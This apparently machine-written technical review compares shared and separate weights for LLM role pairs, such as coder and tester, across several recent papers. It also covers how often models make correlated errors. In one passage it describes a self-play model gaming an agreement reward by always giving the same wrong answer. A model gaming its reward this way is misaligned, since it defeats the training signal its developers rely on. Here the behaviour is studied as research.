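Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters for 150 steps, with the models' long reasoning mode turned off. They trained the smaller model on introductory problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and competition problems, and the larger one on CodeContests. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

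| Model and setup | LiveCodeBench | APPS | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, one untrained coder | 11.6 | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 1.7B, one coder trained with GRPO | 18.8 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.7B, untrained coder and tester | 19.0 | 16.6 | 3.6 |
| 1.7B, shared policy | 20.9 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.7B, separate policies | 24.0 | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| 8B, one untrained coder | 22.8 | 30.2 | 15.75 |
| 8B, one coder trained with GRPO | 25.7 | 37.0 | 12.12 |
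| 8B, untrained coder and tester | 28.0 | 44.4 | 17.6 |
| 8B, shared policy | 30.28 | 45.8 | 18.1 |
| 8B, separate policies | 33.1 | 46.5 | 18.1 |

Separate policies scored an average of 2.37 points higher than a shared policy at 1.7B and 1.17 points higher at 8B. Stronger-MAS reports an average gain of 3.05 points at 1.7B, but that figure matches the average for LiveCodeBench and CodeContests alone, excluding the smaller gain on APPS.

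The choice between shared and separate weights looks more important when we compare the results with the untrained coder and tester rather than with a single coder, since much of the improvement over a single coder comes from the revision loop. At 1.7B, training added an average of 1.4 points with a shared policy and 3.7 with separate policies. At 8B, it added 1.4 and 2.6. If these figures are reliable, the smaller model gained less than half as much from training with shared weights as with separate weights.

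The gap may be narrower at 8B because a larger model has more capacity to learn both roles, or because the two model sizes were trained on different problems.

### Why sharing sometimes won in mathematics

The mathematics experiments use a similar loop. One role, the reasoner, solves the problem in words, and the other writes a Python program that prints the answer. If the two answers differ, both roles revise.

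| Model and setup | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained pair | 13.3 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| 1.7B, shared policy | 16.7 | 16.7 | 39.6 |
| 1.7B, separate policies | 13.3 | 18.3 | 35.2 |
| 8B, untrained pair | 36.6 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| 8B, shared policy | 50.0 | 35.2 | 56.8 |
| 8B, separate policies | 57.0 | 40.0 | 56.6 |

The shared policy's clearest advantage is on OlympiadBench at 1.7B parameters, where it scored 3.7 points above the untrained pair and separate policies scored 0.7 below it. On AIME 2024 at the same size, the shared policy leads by one problem out of 30.

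Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between coding and mathematics to how much the roles overlap. Both mathematics roles solve the same problem, so the one that writes Python can learn from the reasoner's data. A coder and a tester do more distinct jobs, so each benefits from having its own weights.

The results at 8B don't fit this explanation well, though it is plausible. The roles are the same at both sizes, yet at 8B separate policies led by 7.0 and 4.8 points on the two AIME sets, and the shared policy's lead on OlympiadBench shrank to 0.2 points. Perhaps overlap matters most when a model is too small to learn each role well from half of the data.

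The coder and tester also overlap more than the explanation suggests. Xu and colleagues found with TCS that a model trained only to write tests also got better at writing code. Stronger-MAS doesn't measure this overlap directly. Training a model on one role and evaluating it on the other, for both coding and mathematics, would show whether skills transfer more between the mathematics roles than between the coding roles.

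In the games and path planning, the shared and separate versions were never more than three points apart. Stronger-MAS says the choice hardly mattered because both had nearly reached the maximum score. That is true of most of these results, but not of the 1.7B model's results on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where the shared policy solved 10% of puzzles and separate policies solved 11.5%.

### Swapping the trained models

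Zhao and colleagues tested whether the separate policies had specialised by swapping them after training, so that each model received the other role's prompt. With the 1.7B models on a path-planning task, accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. The paper reports no such swap for the coder and tester.

In the path-planning task, one role writes a program that finds a route through a 10-by-10 grid, and the other checks the route and gives the final list of moves. The untrained pair solved 10% of these tasks, slightly more than the swapped models did.

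This is strong evidence that the two models had become different, but it doesn't show that they needed to, since a shared policy solved 96% of the same tasks. The swap may also exaggerate how much ability the models lost, because the two roles must answer in different formats. A model that had learned to always print a program could fail as a planner even if it could still plan.

A related experiment suggests that training the roles together is what matters on this task. When Zhao and colleagues trained each role on its own and then combined the two, the pair solved only 16% of tasks. The roles had to learn to use each other's output, which they could do with either shared or separate weights.

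### How much the comparison controls for

As in Code-A1, the two separate models together have twice as many weights as the shared model. Stronger-MAS doesn't include a single model with about 3.4 billion parameters, which would match the pair's total at the smaller size.

Each separate policy learned from about half as many outputs as the shared policy and still did better on code, which makes the result more impressive. But all the runs used the same learning rate and mini-batch size, which might suit one version better than the other, and Stronger-MAS reports no separate tuning. If the mini-batches are the same size either way, pooling the data gives the shared policy about twice as many updates per training step. If the pooled data goes into larger batches, each role has less influence on each update.

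Random variation is a bigger concern. CodeContests has a standard test set of 165 problems, and the reported scores fit that number well. If Zhao and colleagues used that set, the increase from 4.8% to 7.8% means 13 problems solved instead of 8. Even if the separate policies solved the same 8 problems as the shared policy and 5 more, a difference that one-sided would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

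*Benchmark Results*, a documentation page for the project's software, PettingLLMs, says that every improvement is statistically significant, based on three training runs and 200 test examples per task. It also says that the paper reports standard errors, but the paper's results tables have none. The coding scores don't fit that description either, because an average over three runs of 200 problems would be a multiple of one sixth of a percentage point, and no such multiple rounds to the reported 20.9%.

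Separate policies never did worse than a shared one on the coding benchmarks, which is some evidence in their favor. But the three benchmarks at each size all evaluate the same trained models, so one training run that happened to go well could raise all three scores. The six comparisons are therefore closer to two independent pieces of evidence than to six.

The largest gap in the evidence is that the paper doesn't report how many tests were correct, how many bugs they caught or how often a wrong program passed. Its evidence about the tester is mostly a single example, in which the task is to compute a sum over the list `[3, 6, 2, 1, 4]`. Before training, the tester left out the expected output in one attempt, and in another it gave the right answer, 77, but with the wrong labels. After training, it gave 77 with the right labels, so the example shows the tester learning the required format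 rather than getting better at finding bugs.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the coder and tester needed fewer turns to agree as training went on, which they take as a sign of better collaboration. That could mean that more first drafts were correct, or that the tests got easier, since an attempt ends as soon as the program passes. The share of wrong programs among those that passed would distinguish the two explanations.

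Because the benchmarks score only the final program, we don't know which role benefited from having its own weights. The separate coder may write better first drafts or make better use of mismatches, or the separate tester may write better tests. Jin and colleagues mixed trained and untrained models in ReVeal to separate such effects. Here, one could pair the separate coder with the shared policy as tester, then the separate tester with the shared policy as coder. Reporting the score after the first turn would also help, since the tester doesn't affect the program until the second.

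### The cost of a second model

Stronger-MAS measures how much training time a tester adds, but not how much separate weights add. On four H100 GPUs, one training step for a single coder took about four minutes to generate outputs and one minute to update the model. With a coder and tester, generation took about eight minutes and the update took about two. At that pace, 150 steps would take about 25 hours instead of 12.5.

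Splitting the weights shouldn't add much computation, because both versions generate the same number of outputs and each output trains only one model. The main extra requirement is memory. Zhao and colleagues' system gives each model its own group of GPUs and sends each role's outputs to the group that trains its model.

PettingLLMs' *Three-Level Agent Specialization* gives these estimates for two roles built on a 7B model, including a version where each role has its own adapter.

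| Resource | One shared model | Shared base, two adapters | Two full models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory in training | 28 GB | 30 GB | 56 GB |
| GPU memory in use | 14 GB | 14 GB | 28 GB |
| Relative training time | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |

The training figures seem too low. At two bytes per number, 28 GB would hold only the weights and gradients of a 7B model. Zhao and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that also stores two running averages for every weight. Mixed-precision training with Adam typically needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for one 7B model and 224 GB for two. Two full models still need about twice as much memory as one, but that was practical at this scale, since all the experiments ran on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs.

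The time estimates are doubtful too. PettingLLMs gives the same training time for a single coder as for a shared coder-tester pair, but the pair took twice as long in the paper's own measurements.

With separate weights, Stronger-MAS also has to keep the second model in memory after training, because its revision loop uses both the coder and the tester. Code-A1 can discard its tester once training ends. A shared policy can fill both roles with one copy of the weights.

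Adapters would avoid most of this overhead. *MapCoder-Lite* (2025) turned one 7B model into four specialised agents, including a coder and a debugger, by giving each its own small adapter. Accuracy on xCodeEval, a programming benchmark, rose from 13.2% to 28.3%. Those agents also learned from the outputs of stronger models, so the result doesn't show how much the separate adapters contributed.

PettingLLMs recommends adapters for most uses, including a coder and tester, and its software supports training them with AT-GRPO. But the paper's main comparison covers only one fully shared model and two separate full models. Adding a version with two adapters would show whether the coder and tester each need a full model, or whether a small set of separate weights gives most of the gain.

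## When two roles pull the same weights in different directions

In Stronger-MAS's coding experiments, separate weights beat shared weights by at most 3.1 points. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, report a gap of 17.4 points, which they attribute partly to role interference. They train a model to call tools, which means answering a request by choosing a function, such as one that books flights, and filling in its arguments. One role, the task-writer, invents the requests and the other, the solver, answers them. Neither role is a coder or a tester, so the result is only indirect evidence about that pair, but it is a warning that sharing weights can seriously hurt performance.

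### Tool-R0's 17-point gap

Both of Tool-R0's models start from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task-writer produces a request, a menu of tools and a tool call that serves as the reference answer. It earns reward for following the format, writing a call that fits the menu and the request, and choosing a suitable difficulty. The solver attempts each task eight times, and the task-writer gets full credit for difficulty if between 25% and 75% of the attempts match its answer.

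The task-writer trains for 50 steps, then writes 10,000 tasks with its weights fixed. A filter cuts these to 2,000, and the solver trains on them for 50 steps. The cycle runs three times. The table gives average accuracy on five tool-calling benchmarks.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.85 |
| Shared weights, both roles trained | 30.42 |
| Task-writer never trained | 41.65 |
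| Separate weights, both roles trained | 47.84 |

(The full system's five published scores actually average 47.29, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Training the task-writer on its own weights added 6.2 points. Training both roles on shared weights gave a result 11.2 points lower than training only the solver.

Acikgoz and colleagues argue that the task-writer has to explore a huge range of possible requests while the solver has to be precise, so their updates conflict and the model forgets what it learned in each role. That is plausible, but they don't measure the conflict. They also don't describe how they set up the shared run, which might have alternated the two 50-step phases on one set of weights or mixed both roles' outputs in every update. We don't know whether it had the same number of steps or any tuning of its own.

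Their error breakdown covers the starting model and the full system but not the shared run. The shared model may have chosen the wrong tools or mixed up the two roles' output formats, which use some of the same tags. Those failures would need different fixes.

Random variation is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The paper has no full analysis of variation between runs, but it reports that preliminary repetitions gave similar results. The gap may not carry over to larger models. With 3 billion parameters, the full system gained only 4.5 points over its starting model, so a 17-point gap would require sharing to make the model much worse than before training.

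### How one role's update can hurt the other

In a model with only two weights, the coder's gradient, the direction that raises its expected reward fastest, might be (1, 0.2), and the tester's might be (−0.6, 0.8). Both gradients increase the second weight, but they move the first in opposite directions.

For a small step, a role's improvement is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the step. If the model follows the sum of the two gradients, the coder's improvement is

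$$\Delta J_C \approx \eta\, g_C\cdot(g_C+g_T) = \eta\left(\lVert g_C\rVert^2 + g_C\cdot g_T\right)$$

where η is the learning rate. The first term is what the coder would gain from its own update, and the second is the effect of the tester's. Here the first term is 1.04 and the second is −0.44 (leaving out η), so the coder gains 0.60. The tester gains 0.56 instead of 1.00.

The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures how closely they agree, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Here it is about −0.43. The table also includes one tester whose gradient agrees with the coder's and another whose gradient conflicts at the same angle as in this example but is three times as long.

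| Tester's gradient | Cosine | Coder's gain, separate | Coder's gain, shared | Tester's gain, separate | Tester's gain, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.43 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.75 | 1.04 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| (−1.8, 2.4) | −0.43 | 1.04 | −0.28 | 9.00 | 7.68 |

Interference depends on the relative size of the two updates as well as their directions. Each role benefits from the other's update when the gradients agree, and both can still improve, but more slowly, when the gradients conflict. The coder gets worse only in the last row, where the tester's gradient is large enough to outweigh the coder's.

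Alternating between the roles doesn't remove the problem. If the tester trains first, the coder loses 0.44 from the tester's step and then gains 1.04 from its own, so the net gain is again 0.60. Over 50 steps the approximation breaks down because both gradients change as the weights move, so the actual damage could be larger or smaller.

The second row overstates the benefit of sharing, because part of the coder's extra gain comes from a longer step, and optimisers such as Adam largely cancel differences in gradient length. If every step had a length of 1, the coder would gain 1.02 by following its own gradient, 0.95 by following the sum in the second row and 0.56 by following the sum in the first. No direction beats a role's own gradient for a step of fixed length, so any lasting benefit from sharing must come from something this calculation leaves out, such as less noisy updates or skills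 the model wouldn't learn from that role's data alone.

### A smaller gap in mathematics

In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also compared one model with two, this time in mathematics. In their system, PasoDoble, the task-writer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. Its reward rises as the solver's success rate falls, but drops to zero if 20% or fewer of the solver's answers match the task-writer's, since that usually means the task-writer's answer is wrong.

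With Qwen3-1.7B, the two-model setup averaged 38.27% on six benchmarks and the single model averaged 35.10%. The single model had scored higher before reinforcement learning, with 26.70% after a round of supervised training to learn the formats, compared with 24.63% for the separate solver. Reinforcement learning then added 8.4 points to the single model's score and 13.6 to the separate solver's. The two setups tied on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and differed most on harder problems such as those in AMC, an American mathematics competition.

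When the task-writer had its own weights but was never trained, the solver averaged 36.05%. Sharing weights was again worse than leaving one role untrained, but only by about one point, which could easily be noise. The comparison covers one model size, and the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

### When one model learns both roles

Three other systems train a single model in all its roles and do better than when they leave out the task-writer's training.

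The best-known example is *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from the one behind Stronger-MAS. One model invents a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or reconstructs a program from examples. As task-writer, it gets a higher reward for tasks that it solves less often, but nothing for tasks that it always or never solves.

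This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score in coding and mathematics from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solving role raised it to 45.4. Training the task-writer on the same weights therefore added 1.4 points, whereas in Tool-R0 it did serious harm.

That figure combines two effects, because training the task-writer can produce better tasks but also changes the solver's weights. In PasoDoble, where the task-writer had its own weights, training it added 1.1 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. Absolute Zero's 1.4 points are near the bottom of that range, so a small amount of interference could be cancelling part of the benefit. Zhao and colleagues suggest interference as a reason for the modest gain.

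Their method also avoids a problem that can look like interference. Suppose two programs earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and two tests earn 0.3 and 0.1. If training compares every reward with the overall average of 0.5, it encourages both programs and discourages both tests, even the better one. With a separate average for each role, the better output in each pair gets +0.1 and the worse one gets −0.1. Absolute Zero keeps six separate averages, one for each combination of role and task type. GRPO does something similar when each role has its own groups.

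*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one Qwen2.5-3B model as a task-writer, a solver and a judge that scores both. Training raised the average over 22 benchmarks from 55.33 to 59.87. Stopping training for the solver role alone lowered the result by 2.08 points, compared with 1.97 for the task-writer and 2.63 for the judge.

These similar losses are odd because the benchmarks test question answering, yet the model improved by about 2.5 points over its starting score even when the solver received no training. Training in the other two roles must have changed how it answered. But the judge was rewarded only for writing its score in the correct format, so training didn't directly reward better judgments. Some of the transfer may come from better formatting, which makes answers and scores easier to extract. Chen and colleagues don't report how much their results vary between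 runs, so differences of about half a point between roles mean little.

The clearest case for transfer is OPT-Zero, a model built from Qwen3-8B-Base in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It works on optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest way to supply a set of shops. The task-writer describes a problem in words, writes it as equations and constraints, and writes code to solve it. The solver sees only the description and has to produce the equations, constraints and code itself. Specialised software such as Gurobi finds the best possible value, which serves as the trusted answer.

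OPT-Zero averaged 81.6% across six benchmarks, compared with 75.1% when only the solver trained. Training only the solver also made the task-writer's solutions correct more often, although the task-writer received no reward of its own. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passing between the roles through the shared weights.

Their explanation is convincing for this pair of roles, because writing a problem includes solving it. But it doesn't show that sharing weights is better than separating them, since none of their main ablations gives each role its own weights. The table lists the five systems, but their scores come from different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

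| System | Model size | Task-writer not trained | One model, all roles trained | Two models, both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-R0 | 1.5B | 41.65 | 30.42 | 47.84 |
| PasoDoble | 1.7B | 36.05 | 35.10 | 38.27 |
| Multi-Agent Evolve | 3B | 57.90 | 59.87 | not run |
| Absolute Zero | 7B | 45.4 | 46.8 | not run |
| OPT-Zero | 8B | 75.1 | 81.6 | not run |

In the last three rows, the untrained task-writer still used the solver's changing weights, so it could improve indirectly. In the first two, it kept its original weights.

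Training both roles on one model hurt the two smallest models and helped the three larger ones. This fits the idea that a small model lacks the capacity for both roles, as does the narrowing gap between Stronger-MAS's two model sizes. But the tasks and training methods also differed, and nobody ran the two-model version of the three larger systems, so separate weights might have worked even better for them.

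Overlap between the roles can't explain the pattern by itself. Stronger-MAS attributes some of its results to overlap, and OPT-Zero's roles clearly have a lot in common. But Tool-R0's task-writer also has to write the correct tool call, just as its solver does, and sharing weights did the most damage there.

### Bad tasks can look like interference

A system that writes its own tasks can also fail because the tasks are bad. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a single Qwen3-4B model that wrote short Python programs and predicted their output. They varied both the solver's reward and the filter on its training tasks.

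The solver's reward was either trusted or based on agreement. The trusted reward compared its answer with the program's real output. The agreement reward was the share of the model's 16 answers that matched, right or wrong. With the filter on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice; otherwise, any readable program could enter.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language for integer arithmetic, in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table shows the share of correct predictions, and gives a range for cases where they also varied the task-writer's reward.

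| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Trusted | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Trusted | off | below 0.01 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | off | below 0.01 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the filter, the agreement reward worked almost as well as the trusted one. Without it, every Python run collapsed. Under the agreement reward, the model learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earns the maximum reward. Under the trusted reward, the pool filled with programs whose output could change between runs, so even the "real" output was unreliable.

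Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That holds for Python, but in the tiny language the trusted reward prevented a collapse even without the filter, because the language itself ruled out ambiguous outputs. The solver needs unambiguous tasks. Without them, comparing its answers with the program's output isn't enough.

Giving only one role a trusted reward can make training collapse sooner. This happened in the Python run when the task-writer's reward was based on real outputs while the solver was rewarded for agreement and the filter was off. The researchers think this task-writer produced cleaner programs, which let the solver settle more quickly on a shared wrong answer.

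They also tried letting a fraction of the invalid programs through, with both roles' rewards based on the model's own answers. Accuracy was 0.67 with a strict filter, 0.65 when 20% of invalid programs got through and 0.004 at 40%. Letting 5% through from the start also gave 0.67, but a run that switched from a strict filter to 5% after 150 steps ended at 0.48. It would be strange if letting invalid programs through later did more harm, so individual runs probably vary a good deal, though not nearly enough to explain the drop from 0.67 to almost zero.

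All of these runs used one model for both roles, so we can't tell from them whether filtering matters more than separating the weights. But they show that the same shared model can learn well or fail completely depending on its training data. A poor score from a shared model is therefore weak evidence of conflicting gradients unless we know its tasks were as good as those of the separate models.

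Tool-R0 gives good reason to worry about this. It never runs the tool calls and treats the task-writer's own answer as correct. In one of the paper's examples of the task-writer's progress, the user asks for a flight in the first week of July 2023, but the "correct" call books it for 1 June, so a solver that chose July would lose reward.

Tool-R0 has the solver attempt each task several times and keeps the tasks on which its answers agree with the task-writer's. In the shared run, the same weights presumably wrote the answers and checked them, so errors common to both roles may have passed this filter more easily. The shared solver could then have done badly because it trained on worse tasks, even if the two roles' gradients never conflicted. Training a fresh solver on the shared model's tasks, and another on the separate task-writer's, would show how much of the 17-point gap comes from the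 data.

PasoDoble also lacks a trusted answer. In a sample of the questions that passed its filter for training the solver, about 27% had wrong answers, judging by answers from GPT-5 mini. The share could have been higher in its one-model run, but the paper doesn't report it.

Most coder-tester systems are better protected against the kind of collapse that Pu and colleagues found, because they rely on trusted tests or reference solutions. These safeguards should work whether or not the roles share weights, but they don't prevent role interference, because the two roles' rewards can pull the weights in different directions even when both are correct.

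### A shared base with an adapter for each role

Separate adapters on a frozen base offer a middle course between one fully shared model and two full models. For one of the model's weight matrices, the coder and tester use

$$W_C = W_0 + B_C A_C \qquad\qquad W_T = W_0 + B_T A_T$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen matrix, and each product of *B* and *A* is one role's correction to it. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, in which *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, contains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

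When the coder and tester have separate adapters on a frozen base, the coder's updates change only its own adapter, so they can neither damage nor help the tester. In terms of interference and transfer, the two roles behave like separate models, though each has less freedom to change than a fully trained model.

A third adapter that both roles use and train could restore some transfer:

$$W_C = W_0 + B_S A_S + B_C A_C \qquad\qquad W_T = W_0 + B_S A_S + B_T A_T$$

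The two-weight example shows why this might work. The coder's gradient is (1, 0.2) and the tester's is (−0.6, 0.8), so they have opposite signs for the first weight and the same sign for the second. Suppose each role gets its own copy of the first weight, and both roles share the second.

| Setup | Coder's gain | Tester's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights shared | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Both weights separate | 1.04 | 1.00 |
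| First separate, second shared | 1.20 | 1.16 |

The mixed setup does best because it removes the conflict between the roles while keeping the changes they agree on. As before, some of the advantage comes from taking a longer step. A real model is also harder to divide, because nobody knows in advance which changes the roles should share, and these may differ over the course of training.

Neither MapCoder-Lite nor Stronger-MAS settles how well separate adapters work for a coder and a tester. A fair comparison would include one fully trained shared model, two fully trained models, one shared adapter, and an adapter for each role. Without the shared adapter, we couldn't tell whether a difference between separate adapters and a fully trained shared model came from separating the roles or from training fewer weights. The shared adapter should also be twice the size of each separate one, so that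 both versions train the same number of weights.

The same experiment could measure interference directly. At several points in training, researchers could compute the coder's and tester's gradients on a fixed set of tasks and take the cosine between them. They would also need the cosine between two batches from the same role, because gradients from small batches are noisy and can look unrelated even within one role. If the cosine between roles were much lower than the cosine within a role, that would be good evidence of a conflict.

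A simpler check is to save a checkpoint, train it for a few steps on tests alone, and see whether its programs get better or worse. Repeating this with programs alone would show the effect on its tests. The same check could work for Tool-R0's task-writer and solver, with one fixed set of tasks so that changes in data quality don't affect the result.

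## Whether a separate tester catches what the coder misses

Separate weights stop the tester's updates from damaging the coder. Developers may also hope that one model will understand a task the other misreads. Whether it does depends on how often the two make the same mistake, which developers of coder-tester systems don't report. The best evidence comes from related experiments with independently written programs, models that judge each other's answers, and single models that check their own work.

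### The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

Suppose the coder and the tester each misread 20% of tasks. If their errors are independent, both misread the same task 4% of the time. If each misreads a share *p* of tasks and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the figure is

$$P(\text{both misread}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both models misread a task is 0.04 + 0.096, or 13.6%. If the coder has misread a task, the chance that the tester has too is 68%, instead of the 20% it would be if their errors were independent.

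A false pass also requires the coder and tester to misread the task in the same way. If the coder reads "at most n" as "less than n" while the tester misunderstands how to break ties, the program will probably fail a test, and someone can investigate. If the misreadings match on three in five of the tasks that both misread, wrong code passes wrong tests on 2.4% of all tasks when errors are independent and on 8.2% when their correlation is 0.6. Two unrelated models may also make the same mistake less often when both are wrong, which would widen the gap.

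Independent errors also have a drawback, because the tester more often misreads a task that the coder got right. This happens 16% of the time if errors are independent, but 6.4% of the time if their correlation is 0.6. Without ground truth, the system then has to determine whether the program or the test is wrong, and it may change a correct program to match a wrong test.

### Wrong code also passes weak tests

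A wrong program can pass a test even when the coder and tester haven't misread the problem in the same way, because a valid test may be too easy to expose the error. *BACE* (2026), a system that improves programs and tests together, assigns one probability to a wrong program passing a valid test and another to a wrong program passing a broken test.

*TestPrism* (2026) sorts 286 failed attempts at test-writing by cause. Half had faulty checks, 35% left out an important input, and 15% had errors in how the tests ran. In one example, the tests for a program that ranks poker hands never compared an ace-low straight with three of a kind, so they passed a program that scored the straight as a high card. Some of the 286 sets of tests failed by rejecting correct programs, so the percentages don't describe only cases where a wrong program passed. They do show that a tester can fail for many reasons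 besides the coder's misunderstanding.

The next table shows when independence matters. It gives the share of tasks misread by the coder on which the wrong program passes the tests, again assuming that when the coder and tester both misread a task, their misreadings match three times in five. Each row assumes a different rate at which the tests miss the bug when the tester has understood the task.

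| Bugs missed by a tester that understands the task | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 36% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% |

Using a separate model to write the tests more than halves the number of wrong programs that pass them if the tester is good, but doesn't reduce it if the tester is poor. A developer whose tester mostly writes easy tests should therefore improve the tests before adding a second model.

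In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes tests for a change to a software project and revises the code using the results. In most of the failures, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's held-out tests. *TDD-Agent* attributes these false passes to a poor understanding of the task as well as weak tests. But an agent that keeps revising until its tests pass will rarely finish with code that fails them, so most of its remaining errors are bound to be false passes. The proportion of false passes is therefore weak evidence of how many errors the tests caught during revision.

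### Why two copies keep the same mistakes

A coder and a tester that start from the same checkpoint begin with the same misreadings. Separate training can remove some of these, but when every output in a group contains the same misreading, GRPO has no better output to reinforce. Training can therefore correct each model's occasional mistakes while leaving the ones it always makes.

Suppose both copies always misread 10% of tasks, and each misreads a second group, another 20% of tasks, half the time, independently of the other. Training then cuts each copy's rate of misreading on the second group from 50% to 10%.

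| | Each copy misreads | Both misread | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 15% | 0.69 |
| After training | 12% | 10.2% | 0.83 |

The correlation between the coder's and tester's errors rises even though both models are better and make fewer joint errors. Correlation alone is a poor measure of a tester, because what matters is how many wrong programs get through. But the remaining errors are the hardest for the pair to detect, and using separate weights hasn't helped catch them.

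Real training may turn out better than this example suggests. A model can apply what it learns from one task to another, and a copy trained to write code may learn different things from a copy trained to write tests. How far the two copies diverge has to be measured.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced the same question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program, and the computer takes a majority vote on their outputs. The reliability expected of this method depends on the programs failing independently.

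For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted program.

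The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as we would expect if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half the faults involved more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis, the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

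Someone writing a test could plausibly make some of these mistakes too. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson suggested that people who write test data are likely to make the same errors as the programmers. They cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

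Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Choosing different agents only partly avoided shared failures. Among pairs from different agent systems in which both programs had some failures, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) for pairs from the same system. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. A tester that made the same mistake would write the wrong expected output and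 approve the program.

Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million for one program to 131 for a group of three. Partial independence is worth having, although a vote can't correct an error that most of the group share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compare same-model and mixed-model groups of programs more broadly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They collected programs by twelve models for 224 competition-style problems, then calculated how much each group gained from voting as a share of the gain expected if its programs failed independently. Groups of three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the expected gain, while groups that included different models achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%.

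Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, and the gap between same-model and different-model pairs roughly doubled. This supports using another model as the tester, because a tester most needs to differ from the coder on edge cases. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution barely changed how often programs failed together.

Groups of programs from the same model were right slightly more often overall than mixed-model groups, by 92% to 90% for groups of three. This is probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed an initial filter, so their programs made up more of the same-model groups. Adding a weak second model can reduce accuracy by more than the extra diversity improves it.

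All three experiments compare programs only with other programs. A tester can choose an input small enough to work through by hand, so it may avoid a mistake it would have made when writing a program.

### What another model family adds

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two wrong answers agree, which is the second condition for a false pass. It used multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning, with no coding tasks. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In another set of results, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

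Having the same developer had a surprisingly small effect on how often models agreed. After controlling for accuracy and other features, it raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. Having the same base architecture added 7.6 points on the second set. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

These figures don't transfer directly to code. Multiple-choice questions deliberately include tempting wrong answers, and a program can be wrong in far more than three ways. Two models from the same company may also differ much more than two copies of one checkpoint. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a tester from another company will make unrelated mistakes.

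Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of models that were less accurate than the one that wrote the key, because the key marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially large for models from the same company as the one that wrote the key. A tester can likewise pass code that shares its mistakes if nobody checks its expected outputs.

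*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models check answers, using 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. One model answered a question, then the same model, another from its family, or one from a different family read the answer and judged it correct or incorrect. The nine benchmarks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication and factual knowledge, but none involved coding.

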